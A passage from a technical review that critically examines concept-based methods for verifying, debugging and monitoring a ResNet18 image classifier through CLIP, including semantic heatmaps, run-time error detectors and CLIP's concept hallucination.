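This is feasible because both sides of the rule are linear. Let w be a ResNet18 embedding, Mw + d its mapped version, and q₁ and q₂ the concept vectors for "wheels" and "ears", scaled to length one. The head outputs "truck" if the truck score in Aw + b is at least as high as each of the nine others, which gives nine linear inequalities in w. The predicate wheels > ears fails if

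q₂·(Mw + d) ≥ q₁·(Mw + d)

This inequality is also linear, since the length of Mw + d cancels out. A solver can therefore search for an embedding that satisfies all ten inequalities at once. Any such embedding is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the rule for the region. The open-source solver SCIP needed no more than a few seconds per rule. A head with several non-linear layers would need a more powerful solver.

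Choosing the region is the difficult part. A rule about all possible embeddings would fail on points that correspond to no real picture, so Mangal and colleagues used boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each of the 512 features. For trucks, the largest box was just big enough to contain every image that ResNet18 labels "truck". A second box covered only the correctly labelled ones. They also divided these images into groups with similar patterns of active neurons, which gave 11 smaller boxes.

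They measured how badly a rule could fail inside each box, and the worst failures were milder in smaller boxes. But all the rules held in only two of the 11 small boxes for trucks and one of the ten for cars. Each of these three boxes contained only one valid embedding, so proving the rules there gives no more information than running the network on that one picture.

The shape of the box explains much of this. The margin by which "wheels" beats "ears", before dividing by the length of the embedding, is v·w plus a constant, where v = Mᵀ(q₁ − q₂). If feature i can move a distance of rᵢ either way from the centre of the box, the lowest possible margin is

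(margin at the centre) − Σ |vᵢ| rᵢ

if one ignores the head's inequalities. At that point all 512 features take their worst values at once, which practically never happens in a real picture. Suppose that the features varied independently, contributed equally to the margin, and could each move one standard deviation. The worst corner would then be √512, or about 23, standard deviations of the margin below the centre.

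Smaller boxes don't solve the problem. For CLIP, Mangal and colleagues tried boxes that extend 0.25, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the average embedding of a class. The solver found counterexamples to every rule in all of them, and the violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest box to about 6 in the largest. Even the largest box may leave out most real pictures. If the features were independent and normally distributed, only about one embedding in 20 billion would have all 512 of them within two standard deviations. Real features are correlated, so the true share must be much higher, but a box is still a poor description of where truck embeddings lie. Mangal and colleagues call defining a better region an important open challenge.

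### How to build a heatmap

Hu and colleagues gave up on proof and kept the satisfaction probabilities. Their semantic heatmap is a grid with the 18 concepts along both sides. The cell in row "wheels" and column "ears" belongs to the predicate wheels > ears, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 cells. They use several versions:

- A single-input heatmap describes one picture. Each cell is 1 if the predicate holds and 0 if it doesn't.
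- A summary heatmap by true class averages the single-input heatmaps of pictures with the same correct label, so each cell is a satisfaction probability. It can cover all trucks, or only the trucks that the classifier gets wrong.
- A summary heatmap by predicted class does the same for pictures to which the classifier gives the same label, whatever they really show. It is useful when nobody knows the true label.
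- A differential heatmap contains the absolute difference between two other heatmaps, cell by cell.
- A binarised heatmap turns each satisfaction probability into 1 if it reaches a threshold and into 0 otherwise.

An invented example with three concepts shows how they fit together. Suppose that the mapped embedding of a truck has a cosine similarity of 0.27 to "wheels", 0.25 to "metallic" and 0.21 to "tail". Its single-input heatmap is:

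| | wheels | metallic | tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **wheels** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **metallic** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **tail** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grid contains the same information as the ranking "wheels, metallic, tail". The diagonal is always 0, since no concept can rank above itself, and each cell above the diagonal determines its mirror image below. So the full grid of 18 concepts has 324 cells but only 153 separate comparisons, and for a single picture, one ranking of the concepts determines them all.

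Now take five correctly classified trucks. Three have the ranking above, one has metallic, wheels, tail, and one has wheels, tail, metallic. Four other trucks are failures. One of them has the ranking wheels, metallic, tail, one has metallic, wheels, tail, and two have metallic, tail, wheels. The six cells off the diagonal are then as follows, with a threshold of 0.6 for the binarised versions:

| Predicate | Correct | Failures | Difference | Correct, binarised | Failures, binarised |
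|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheels > metallic | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| metallic > wheels | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| wheels > tail | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| tail > wheels | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| metallic > tail | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| tail > metallic | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer would conclude from the differences that something is wrong with "wheels". But metallic > tail also differs, and the failures do better on that comparison than the correct predictions. A differential heatmap doesn't show this because it drops the sign of the difference.

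### Trucks that ResNet18 gets right

Hu and colleagues work through one class in detail. RIVAL10 has 502 test images of trucks, of which ResNet18 labels 474 correctly.

For these 474, most of the 72 expected predicates have high satisfaction probabilities. The exceptions are metallic > tail and several predicates with "text", such as text > tail and text > horns. Hu and colleagues conclude that ResNet18 has difficulty identifying text and distinguishing "metallic" from "tail". The conclusion about text is doubtful, since CLIP's embeddings have the same weakness.

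They also find that tail > beak usually holds for trucks, which have neither. They suggest that other things in the pictures or dependencies between the concepts may be responsible.

A simpler possibility is that some concept vectors are closer than others to pictures in general. Comparing two concepts removes the offset that all text embeddings share, but not the offset of each individual concept. If the vector for "tail" had a high similarity to almost any photograph, tail > beak would usually hold, and metallic > tail and text > tail would often fail, which is what Hu and colleagues found. Checking tail > beak on pictures of ships and frogs would help to test this explanation.

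*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, a later paper from some of the same researchers, subtracts the average embedding before measuring similarity. For a mapped embedding z and an average μ, the comparison then depends on

(z − μ)·(q₁ − q₂)

The result is positive if "wheels" outscores "ears" by more than it does on an average picture. This seems a better test for an individual truck, although it changes the meaning of the predicate.

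### Trucks that ResNet18 gets wrong

ResNet18 mislabels the other 28 trucks. CLIP labels 22 of these correctly, and the test from the previous section attributes 8 of ResNet18's errors on them to the encoder and 14 to the head. Hu and colleagues made a summary heatmap for each group and compared it with the one for the 474 correct predictions.

The average difference over all 324 cells was 0.115 for the encoder errors and 0.077 for the head errors. Hu and colleagues see this as support for their diagnosis. A heatmap describes the encoder's output, so it should look abnormal when the encoder is at fault and fairly normal when only the head is.

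The 72 expected predicates gave a similar picture. For head errors, only wheels > wings and text > tail differed by more than 0.2. For encoder errors, Hu and colleagues list ten predicates with differences between 0.25 and 0.45:

- four with "wheels", compared with tail, long-snout, wings and patterned
- four with "text", compared with horns, long-snout, wet and patterned
- tall > long-snout and long > tail.

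They conclude that the model seems to fail specifically on pictures that contain wheels or text. They also find large differences in comparisons of "mane" with "beak", "colored-eyes" and "ears". These concepts have no obvious connection with trucks, and they take the differences as a sign that unintended features may affect the output, but the differences could also be noise.

### How much could be chance

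If a predicate holds for about half of all trucks, the standard error of its satisfaction probability in a random sample of eight pictures is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18. It falls to 0.13 for 14 pictures and 0.02 for 474. So the encoder errors would show larger differences than the head errors even if neither group was unusual.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each comparison holds for 80% of correctly classified trucks in one direction, and so for 20% in the other, and that the failures are just random draws from the same population. One can then work out the expected average difference from the binomial distribution, counting the 18 diagonal cells as zero:

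| | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 8 | 14 |
| Average difference that Hu and colleagues found | 0.115 | 0.077 |
| Average difference expected by chance | 0.111 | 0.081 |

The match is very close, but it doesn't prove that the failures are ordinary trucks, because the 80% figure is a guess and the real probabilities vary from cell to cell. If most of them are above 95%, chance would produce much smaller differences, and the observed ones would be harder to attribute to it. For now, the two averages give little evidence that the encoder errors look different from the head errors.

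The ten predicates need a similar check, because a search of 72 cells for large differences will find some by chance. Under the same assumption of 80%, a sample of eight would differ by 0.25 or more in about 6% of cells, or four of the 72, which is fewer than ten. However, the predicates are not independent. All twelve expected comparisons with "wheels" use the same similarity between the picture and "wheels", so if that is low for a few pictures, many of the twelve fall together. The ten predicates therefore probably represent about two or three separate findings.

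"Text" is the weaker of the two main concepts. If its comparisons hold for roughly half of the correctly classified trucks, chance alone would make about two of the twelve comparisons differ by 0.25 or more. Because the comparisons tend to be correlated, four such differences are unremarkable.

"Wheels" is more convincing, because its comparisons usually hold for trucks. If a comparison holds for 90% of the correct predictions, it would hold for five or fewer pictures in a random sample of eight only about 4% of the time. Even so, a fall from 90% to 62.5% means that the comparison failed on just three of the eight pictures. It would be worth looking at those three before redesigning anything.

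A permutation test would improve the analysis. It would draw eight of the 474 correctly classified trucks at random, compute the differential heatmap, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often the average or the largest cell exceeds the observed one. This accounts for the dependence between cells and needs no further runs of the network. Pooling the classes would also help, with each failure compared with the correct predictions of its own class. Using all 61 encoder errors and 84 head errors would make the standard errors less than half as large.

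### What a real difference would mean

Even if the difference for "wheels" held up in such a test, it would have at least three possible explanations besides a fault in how ResNet18 handles wheels.

The way the groups were formed could produce this pattern. A picture counts as an encoder error only if CLIP's captions give its mapped embedding a label other than "truck", and an embedding that is far from "truck" will often be far from "wheels" as well. In their work on the map, Moayeri and colleagues found that a linear classifier could label 93.8% of RIVAL10 images correctly from only the similarities between mapped embeddings and concepts. Because the similarities contain so much information about the class, the 324 cells of the encoder-error heatmap may show only what the grouping already established, that the embeddings don't resemble trucks. Head errors are pictures whose mapped embeddings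 do get the label "truck", so their heatmap should look fairly normal for the same reason.

The wheels could also be missing from the pictures. A truck seen from the front or standing in tall grass may show no wheels, in which case the encoder is right not to detect any. Hu and colleagues could check this with RIVAL10's attribute labels. They could also make the same heatmap from CLIP's own embeddings of the eight pictures. If wheels > tail also fails there, the cause is probably the picture or the concept vector.

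Finally, the classifier may not depend on wheels. A heatmap shows which concepts occur together with errors, not which ones cause them. In the paper that introduced RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues covered individual attributes with grey and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell by less than 1 percentage point for most combinations of attribute and model, and they concluded that attributes people find informative are not very important to deep classifiers. These results are averages over many easy pictures, so wheels could still determine the prediction for some hard ones. To find out, one has to remove the concept and see whether the prediction changes, as the 2026 paper on abductive and contrastive explanations does with embeddings.

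This matters because Hu and colleagues suggest using the violated predicates to choose new pictures for retraining. Wheels are already visible in more than 70% of the training images of trucks. If the real problem is an unusual viewpoint, adding a thousand more ordinary pictures of trucks with wheels would probably help very little.

### Which comparisons survive an attack

Hu and colleagues also used heatmaps to study adversarial images. They attacked every truck image in the test set with l∞ PGD, the attack that reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 0%, and compared the summary heatmaps from before and after the attack. They call a predicate robust if its satisfaction probability changed by no more than 0.05.

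Only a few predicates passed, including rectangular > horns and long > ears. The predicates wheels > tail and metallic > long-snout failed, as did most of the 72 expected predicates for trucks. Earlier research attributes adversarial examples to brittle features that a tiny change to the picture can disturb. Hu and colleagues conclude that their heatmaps identify such non-robust features in terms that people understand, and suggest that engineers could focus on these features when repairing the encoder. Mavridou and colleagues include this use of heatmaps in SemaLens, their proposed set of tools.

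Chance is much less of a problem here. Both heatmaps cover all 502 trucks, so a change of 0.05 means a net change in about 25 pictures.

The word "robust" is more of a problem because it means only that the probability stayed about the same. A predicate that holds for 10% of trucks both before and after the attack is also robust. A predicate can also still hold after the attack for a reason that has little to do with how well the encoder represents the two concepts. The attack pushes the embedding of a truck towards some other class. If that class is "ship", rectangular > horns should still hold because it is also true of ships, whereas wheels > tail will probably fail if the class is "dog".

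Another of their heatmaps supports this explanation. It summarises attacked pictures of other classes that ResNet18 labels "truck", and most of the predicates expected for trucks hold for them. So after an attack, the concepts seem to match the new label. In that case, a list of robust predicates mainly shows what trucks have in common with the classes ResNet18 mistakes them for. Sorting the attacked trucks by their new label and comparing each group with ordinary pictures of that class would show how much this explanation leaves unexplained.

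The l₂ attack changed the heatmap very little, and the expected predicates still held, which is unsurprising for such a weak attack. Moayeri and colleagues list versions of ResNet18 trained on images attacked with l₂ limits of 1.0 and 3.0, roughly 32 and 96 times the limit that Hu and colleagues set. These networks still label more than 90% of unaltered RIVAL10 images correctly and would allow a better experiment. If heatmaps identify brittle features, wheels > tail should survive a strong attack much more often in a network trained to withstand one than in one that was not.

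## Predicting errors at run time from the heatmaps

The heatmaps in the previous section describe failures already found by checking labels. Nobody checks the labels after deployment, so Hu and colleagues also tried to use heatmaps to predict failures. They reasoned that the order of the 18 concepts should be different when ResNet18 wrongly labels a picture "truck" than when it does so correctly.

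### How the detector works

Before deployment, Hu and colleagues use pictures with known labels to make two summary heatmaps for each class, one from pictures that ResNet18 correctly assigns to the class and one from pictures that it wrongly assigns to the class. They binarise both heatmaps at a threshold of 0.6.

For a new picture, the detector then works as follows:

1. ResNet18 predicts a label, say "truck".
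2. The map carries the picture's embedding into CLIP's space, where its similarities to the 18 concepts give a single-input heatmap.
3. The detector compares this heatmap with each of the two heatmaps for "truck". The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells that are 1 in both heatmaps divided by the number that are 1 in at least one.
4. If the IoU with the incorrect heatmap is higher, the detector flags the picture. A tie counts as a pass.

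Here is an invented example with three concepts. The new picture's embedding is closest to "metallic", then "wheels", then "tail".

| Predicate | Correct "truck" heatmap | Incorrect "truck" heatmap | New picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheels > metallic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| metallic > wheels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| wheels > tail | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tail > wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| metallic > tail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tail > metallic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

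The new picture's heatmap and the correct heatmap share two 1s, and four cells are 1 in at least one of them, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.50. The IoU with the incorrect heatmap is 2/3 = 0.67. The detector flags the picture because the second IoU is higher, but the picture could still show an ordinary truck with a lot of chrome.

To detect adversarial images, Hu and colleagues used the same procedure but built the second heatmap from attacked images. In both experiments, they built the heatmaps from 75% of the RIVAL10 test images and tested the detector on the other 25%.

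### What has to run after deployment

With heatmaps, CLIP only has to run beforehand. An engineer can store the concept vectors and summary heatmaps, and ResNet18 computes its own embedding anyway, so the only extra layer is the map, which has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 parameters. A more obvious detector would run CLIP on every picture and flag an error whenever CLIP's label differs from ResNet18's. Hu and colleagues mention this option but consider CLIP too heavy to run alongside a deployed classifier.

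In fact, the detector needs even less than that. The order of the concepts depends only on the dot product of each concept vector q, scaled to length one, with the mapped embedding Mw + d:

q·(Mw + d) = (Mᵀq)·w + q·d

The vector Mᵀq and the constant q·d are the same for every picture, so one can compute them in advance. Storing them for all 18 concepts takes 18 × 513 = 9,234 numbers, less than twice as many as in ResNet18's head. The detector therefore needs very little computation and storage, but it also uses little information, only the order of 18 linear scores and the predicted label.

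Whether CLIP is too computationally heavy depends on the application. Mavridou and colleagues also propose using heatmaps at run time, though they report no new detection figures. But another monitor in the same set of tools runs CLIP itself on each image of a sequence, for example to check that a rover on a path eventually reaches a traffic cone.

### Results for attacked pictures

Hu and colleagues made five adversarial sets of the test images, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Two sets used the l∞ and l₂ versions of PGD. A third used FGSM, which takes one large step instead of many small ones, and a fourth used FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fifth was a random mixture.

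| Attack | Attacked pictures flagged | Clean pictures passed | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD l∞ | 67.8% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| FAB l∞ | 68.3% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| FGSM l∞ | 74.0% | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| PGD l₂ | 9.7% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Mixture | 63.1% | 84.7% | 15.3% |

Against the l∞ attacks, a detector based on the heatmaps does far better than one that flags pictures at random, which would flag attacked and clean pictures equally often. With about 1,250 clean pictures held out, chance can't explain the difference.

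The false alarms are a problem, though. The detector for PGD l∞ flags one clean picture in five, and 55% of clean cat pictures. Unless attacks are common, most of its alarms will be false.

Hu and colleagues explain that attacked pictures ResNet18 labels "truck" satisfy most of the comparisons expected for trucks, but comparisons between concepts unrelated to trucks look more random, which reveals the attack. An alarm could therefore depend on whether "mane" scores higher than "beak" in a picture labelled "truck". That may be a good signal of an attack, but an engineer can learn little from it about what is wrong with the picture.

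The l₂ result is uninformative because this attack was too weak to change many of ResNet18's labels, and the detector flags the attacked images about as often as clean ones. A higher detection rate might not even be better, since nearly all of the extra alarms would reject correct predictions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision systems for landing aircraft, describes a similar problem with fog and image noise, where a monitor that reacts to unusual images can reject many that the network handles well.

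The l∞ results are probably too favourable. Hu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy, and they don't mention using separate data to choose it. With this many pictures, tuning a single number shouldn't inflate the results much. A more serious problem is that they trained the detector on examples of the same attack they tested it on. In practice the attacker chooses the attack, so it would be useful to build the heatmaps from FGSM pictures and test them on PGD pictures.

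The attacks also tried only to change ResNet18's label, not to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the heatmaps could also aim for a concept order typical of real trucks. This goal is easy to add because all 18 scores are linear functions of the embedding that the attack already manipulates. Nobody has tested whether such an attack would succeed within the same perturbation limit, but PGD l∞ already reduces ResNet18's accuracy to 0%, so changing the label may well not require the full perturbation allowed.

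### Results for ordinary misclassifications

In their introduction, Hu and colleagues report a detection accuracy of about 80% for both attacks and misclassifications. For attacks this is a reasonable summary, because the share of attacked pictures flagged and the share of clean pictures passed have an average of 79.8% over the three l∞ attacks. For misclassifications, however, the total in their results is a detection rate of 16.3%, with 95.1% of correct predictions passed. The results by predicted class look very different:

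| Predicted class | Failures flagged | Correct predictions passed | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 80.0% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| car | 50.0% | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| plane | 100% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| ship | 50.0% | 42.7% | 57.3% |
| cat | 100% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| dog | 75.0% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| equine | 50.0% | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| deer | 66.7% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| frog | 66.7% | 71.8% | 28.2% |
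| bird | 100% | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Reported total | 16.3% | 95.1% | 4.9% |

The total can't be a weighted average of these rows. No class has a detection rate below 50%, so the overall rate can't be below 50% either. The other total doesn't fit either, since only birds have more than 95.1% of correct predictions passed. For the attacks, however, the totals are close to the averages of the class results.

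Hu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They attribute the low total to the small number of failures available for building heatmaps, and point out that some classes do well, such as trucks at 80% and dogs at 75%. The total may come from a single pair of heatmaps for all classes together, but this is a guess.

The detection rates for individual classes are nearly worthless because they are based on so few failures. A quarter of the 163 failures is about 41, or about four per class. The 80% for trucks is probably four failures out of five, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 99%. The overall rate of 16.3% corresponds to about seven of the 41 failures, with an interval from roughly 7% to 32%. Choosing the threshold on the test data could also matter much more with so few failures than it does for attacks.

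The false alarm rates are more reliable, because each class has about 120 correct predictions in the held-out data, but some of them are very high. The detector flags 92.3% of correct "equine" predictions and only half of the wrong ones, so a flagged "equine" prediction is more likely to be right than an unflagged one, and the same is true of ship predictions.

### A bias towards the smaller group

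The use of IoU may be partly responsible. A single-input heatmap always contains 153 ones, one for each pair of concepts (ignoring ties). A summary heatmap can contain fewer. If "wheels" beats "metallic" in 55% of pictures, neither direction reaches 60%, and both cells are 0. For a summary heatmap with n ones, of which a match the new picture,

IoU = a / (153 + n − a)

Suppose a comparison is equally likely to go either way. In a large group, its satisfaction probability will be close to 50%, and both cells will be 0. But the incorrect heatmap for each class comes from only about 12 failures, and in a group of 12, one of the two directions reaches 60% by chance about 39% of the time. The heatmap then contains a meaningless 1, which matches a new picture half the time.

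Such noise raises the IoU. If noise adds 2h of these cells, on average h of them match, so the numerator and the denominator both grow by h, which increases any fraction below 1. A heatmap from a small group therefore gets an inflated IoU. Here the small group is the failures, so the detector flags too many correct predictions.

This could help explain the result for "equine". Zebras and chestnut horses probably differ in many comparisons, which would leave many cells empty in the heatmap of correct predictions and give the noise in the other heatmap more influence. The effect would be weaker for classes whose failures also vary widely. One could test this explanation by building the heatmap of correct predictions from 12 randomly chosen pictures as well, so that chance can fill in cells in both heatmaps.

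### One correct alarm in ten

Even if one takes the reported total at face value, the detector is not much use for this classifier. Suppose that it checks 5,000 pictures, of which ResNet18 mislabels 163:

- It catches 0.163 × 163 ≈ 27 failures and misses 136.
- It flags 0.049 × 4,837 ≈ 237 correct predictions.

Only 27 of the 264 alarms are right, about one in ten. That is three times as many as picking pictures at random would find, but someone would have to check all 264 to find the 27 mistakes. If the system discarded the flagged pictures instead, its accuracy on the rest would rise only from 96.7% to 97.1%.

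Using the per-class results doesn't help. Their unweighted averages are a detection rate of 73.8% and a false alarm rate of 27.8%. At those rates, the method would catch about 120 failures and raise about 1,345 false alarms, so about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. With the reported total, the detector judges 92.5% of the 5,000 predictions correctly, but a detector that never flagged an error would score 96.7%.

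*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses more informative measures: the errors a monitor removes (safety gain), the errors that remain (residual hazard) and the good outputs lost (availability cost). The heatmap detector would have a safety gain of 0.5%, a residual hazard of 2.7% and an availability cost of 4.7%, as shares of all 5,000 pictures. In the landing study, combining two monitors reduced the hazard from 20.2% to 12.7%, at an availability cost of 27.5%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is and what the system does after an alarm.

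### Simpler detectors that the same data support

Hu and colleagues did not compare their detector with any other method, not even ResNet18's confidence in its label. But their counts show roughly how two simple alternatives would perform.

The first alternative is to run CLIP and flag every disagreement with ResNet18. CLIP labels 145 of the 163 failures correctly, so this would catch at least those. At 98.79% accuracy, CLIP mislabels about 60 of 5,000 pictures, including the other 18 failures. ResNet18 labels the remaining 42 or so correctly, so these would be the false alarms.

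If CLIP is too heavy to run, a detector can use the substitute head from the encoder-or-head test, which combines the map with CLIP's captions for the ten classes. The detector would flag a picture when the substitute head and ResNet18's own head disagree. It would catch all 84 head errors, since the two heads disagree on those by definition. It might also catch some encoder errors, when the two heads give different wrong labels.

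The damaged-head experiment implies that the substitute head mislabels roughly 50 pictures that both CLIP and ResNet18 get right. Those would be false alarms, and up to about 40 more could be among the pictures that CLIP mislabels.

| Detector | Failures caught, of 163 | False alarms, of 4,837 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, reported total | 27 | 237 | 10% |
| Heatmaps, average of class results | 120 | 1,345 | 8% |
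| Map with class captions | at least 84 | about 50 to 90 | about half or more |
| CLIP | at least 145 | about 42 | at least 77% |

So comparing ten class names would probably work much better than comparing 18 concepts. It uses the same map, needs no examples of failures, and stores even fewer numbers. Nobody seems to have tested this detector, and the estimate of 50 assumes that the damaged head predicted at random. But that estimate would have to be badly wrong for the heatmaps to produce fewer false alarms.

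### Prophecy: rules over neurons instead of concepts

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), which shares two researchers with the heatmap work, describes a tool that learns rules for detecting errors from a network's neurons, without concepts or a VLM. The tool runs the network on labelled pictures, records the activations in a chosen layer, and trains a decision tree to predict whether the network's label is right. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if neuron 7 is above 0.4 and neuron 31 is at most 1.2, the prediction is wrong".

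With several layers, each layer's tree gets one vote, and the result is "correct", "incorrect" or, after a tie, "uncertain". The 2025 version stores the trees instead of searching a list of rules, which reduces checking time by almost 70% on average.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, had already measured how well this works. On a small convolutional network with 80.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Prophecy flagged 4.89% of failures and 2.29% of correct predictions, hardly better than chance. They suspected that the trees had been trained on too few failures, because the network was highly accurate on its training images. When they balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions in the trees' training data, the detection rate rose to 73.96%, but the false alarm rate also rose, to 17.88%.

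They also tested SelfChecker, a tool from 2021 that estimates from each layer which class the picture resembles most, and raises an alarm if most of the selected layers disagree with the final label. It flagged 63.99% of failures and only 2.97% of correct predictions, but took more than 22 minutes to check the 10,000 test images, compared with 26 seconds for Prophecy.

These rates come from a network that fails six times as often as ResNet18 does on RIVAL10. The next table applies them to 5,000 pictures with 163 failures. It shows how much the failure rate matters, but it doesn't rank the methods, because failures on CIFAR-10 may be easier or harder to detect than those on RIVAL10.

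| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecy | 8 | 111 | 7% |
| Prophecy, balanced data | 121 | 865 | 12% |
| SelfChecker | 104 | 144 | 42% |
| Heatmaps, reported total | 27 | 237 | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, 51.5% of the alarms from the balanced version of Prophecy were right. With the same detection and false alarm rates, that share falls to 12% here because there are fewer failures.

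Pinconschi and colleagues conclude that a third tool, DeepInfer, did best on average, but their counts for it can't be right. The failures a detector catches and those it misses should add up to the network's 1,955 errors. For DeepInfer they add up to 4,401, while the counts labelled as false alarms and missed failures add up to exactly 1,955. The counts seem to be in the wrong categories. Pinconschi and colleagues also left out the network's own confidence, citing earlier studies that had found it unreliable, so this comparison too lacks the baseline that takes the least computation.

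Gopinath and colleagues later tried Prophecy on CLIP itself, using RIVAL10 pictures of cars and trucks. The CLIP model was larger than the one in the heatmap experiments and had a zero-shot accuracy of 98.12% on 5,173 images. They took all 97 misclassified pictures and 400 correctly classified ones, and recorded 263,168 activations for each picture.

The best rule for errors was right every time on the training data. On the test data, its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) was 36.36% and its detection rate was 8.16%. These figures imply that it flagged 4 of the 49 failures and 7 of the 100 correct predictions. A precision of 36% is about what random flagging would achieve, since 33% of the test pictures were failures. The rule for correct predictions also did about as well as chance, with a precision of 66.99% when 67% of the test pictures were correctly classified. Gopinath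 and colleagues see potential in these rules, but these results give little reason for optimism.

The likely cause is overfitting. With 263,168 activations and only about 350 training pictures, a decision tree will almost always find a few neurons that separate right from wrong predictions by coincidence. A detector with 18 concept scores has far fewer such chances, which is an advantage of describing embeddings with a short concept vocabulary. To find out whether the concepts help in any other way, one could train the same simple model to predict errors, once from the 18 concept scores and once from the ten class scores that ResNet18 already computes, and compare the two on the same held-out failures.

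## How reliable CLIP is as the reference model

The heatmaps, the concept rules and the run-time detector all treat a high similarity to "wheels" as evidence that an embedding contains wheels. But CLIP might give "wheels" a similar score for any truck, whether or not its wheels are visible. A low score for a misclassified truck would then show only that its embedding is not very truck-like, which an engineer could already have guessed from the wrong label.

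### Pictures with and without the concept

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores a picture on a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Many of these models take the scores from CLIP, which saves the work of annotating pictures.

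Each test used two classes and a concept that belongs to only one of them, such as the classes Model T and turnstile and the concept "wheel". Kazmierczak and colleagues drew three groups of pictures at random: Model Ts with a visible wheel, Model Ts without one, and turnstiles. They then averaged CLIP's similarity to "wheel" over each group. CLIP fails when the group without the concept scores higher than the group with it.

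They did this on three datasets:

- ImageNet, with outlines of object parts from a separate dataset, PartImageNet++ (ten triplets of two classes and a concept)
- MonumAI, 908 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as "pointed arch" (nine triplets)
- CUB, photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts such as "black wingtips" (ten triplets).

| Dataset | Right class, concept present | Right class, concept absent | Other class | Failure rate |
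|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |

The scores are apparently cosine similarities multiplied by 100. On ImageNet, removing the part lowered the average score by 0.17, while changing the class as well lowered it by another 4.36, about 26 times as much. On CUB, the pictures without the concept scored slightly higher than those with it. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination, meaning that CLIP's score indicates a concept because the rest of the picture suggests it.

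When Kazmierczak and colleagues kept the class fixed, the AUROC of CLIP's score fell to 0.495 on ImageNet, 0.550 on MonumAI and 0.485 on CUB, where 0.5 is chance. Moayeri and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.8 for concept vectors on RIVAL10, but that dataset mixes trucks with dogs and frogs, so a score that only detected vehicles would predict "wheels" well.

The fixed-class result is more relevant to debugging. Hu and colleagues compare misclassified trucks with correctly classified trucks, and CLIP's scores do worst when both groups belong to the same class, as they do here.

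The test has its own problems, and they probably make CLIP look worse than it is:

- Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures without the concept include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. A picture of a lesser panda with no paws in it is likely to be a portrait.
- On CUB, the labels for where a concept appears came from an automatic detector. A golden-winged warbler "without" a white belly may simply be one whose belly the detector missed.
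- The sample of concepts is small. If each triplet counts as one case, a failure rate of 40% in ten cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 74%. Drawing more pictures for the same triplets doesn't add new concepts.

Other evidence supports this, though less strongly. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that looks for attributes a model relies on. The agent found that CLIP's score for "teacher" depends on a classroom setting. In generated images, the average score was 0.22 with the setting and 0.17 without it. The difference was smaller in real photographs, where the averages were 0.25 and 0.23.

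### The proposed remedy

Kazmierczak and colleagues also propose a correction called CHILI, which tries to separate the part of the score that comes from the object from the part that comes from its surroundings. It relies on the structure of CLIP's vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, units that move information between patches. Apart from a remainder, the final embedding is a sum of one vector per patch, layer and head. The similarity to a text is therefore a sum as well:

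score = Σ A(patch, layer, head) + remainder

CHILI works in three steps:

1. For each head, it smooths the grid of patch values with a median filter. This removes isolated extreme values, which vision transformers tend to produce in patches that store information about the whole picture.
2. It gives each head a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well the head's above-average patches overlap with annotated outlines of concepts in the training images.
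3. It adds up the weighted values to get an object score and assigns the rest to context.

The object score then replaces the full CLIP score, with no further training of CLIP.

| Dataset | AUROC, full score | AUROC, CHILI | Bottleneck accuracy, full score | Bottleneck accuracy, CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
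| CUB | 0.485 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |

CHILI lowers accuracy only slightly, but its benefit is also small. Even on ImageNet, a picture with the part scores higher than one without it only about 60% of the time. On CUB, CHILI does no better than locate-then-correct, an earlier correction that reached 0.532.

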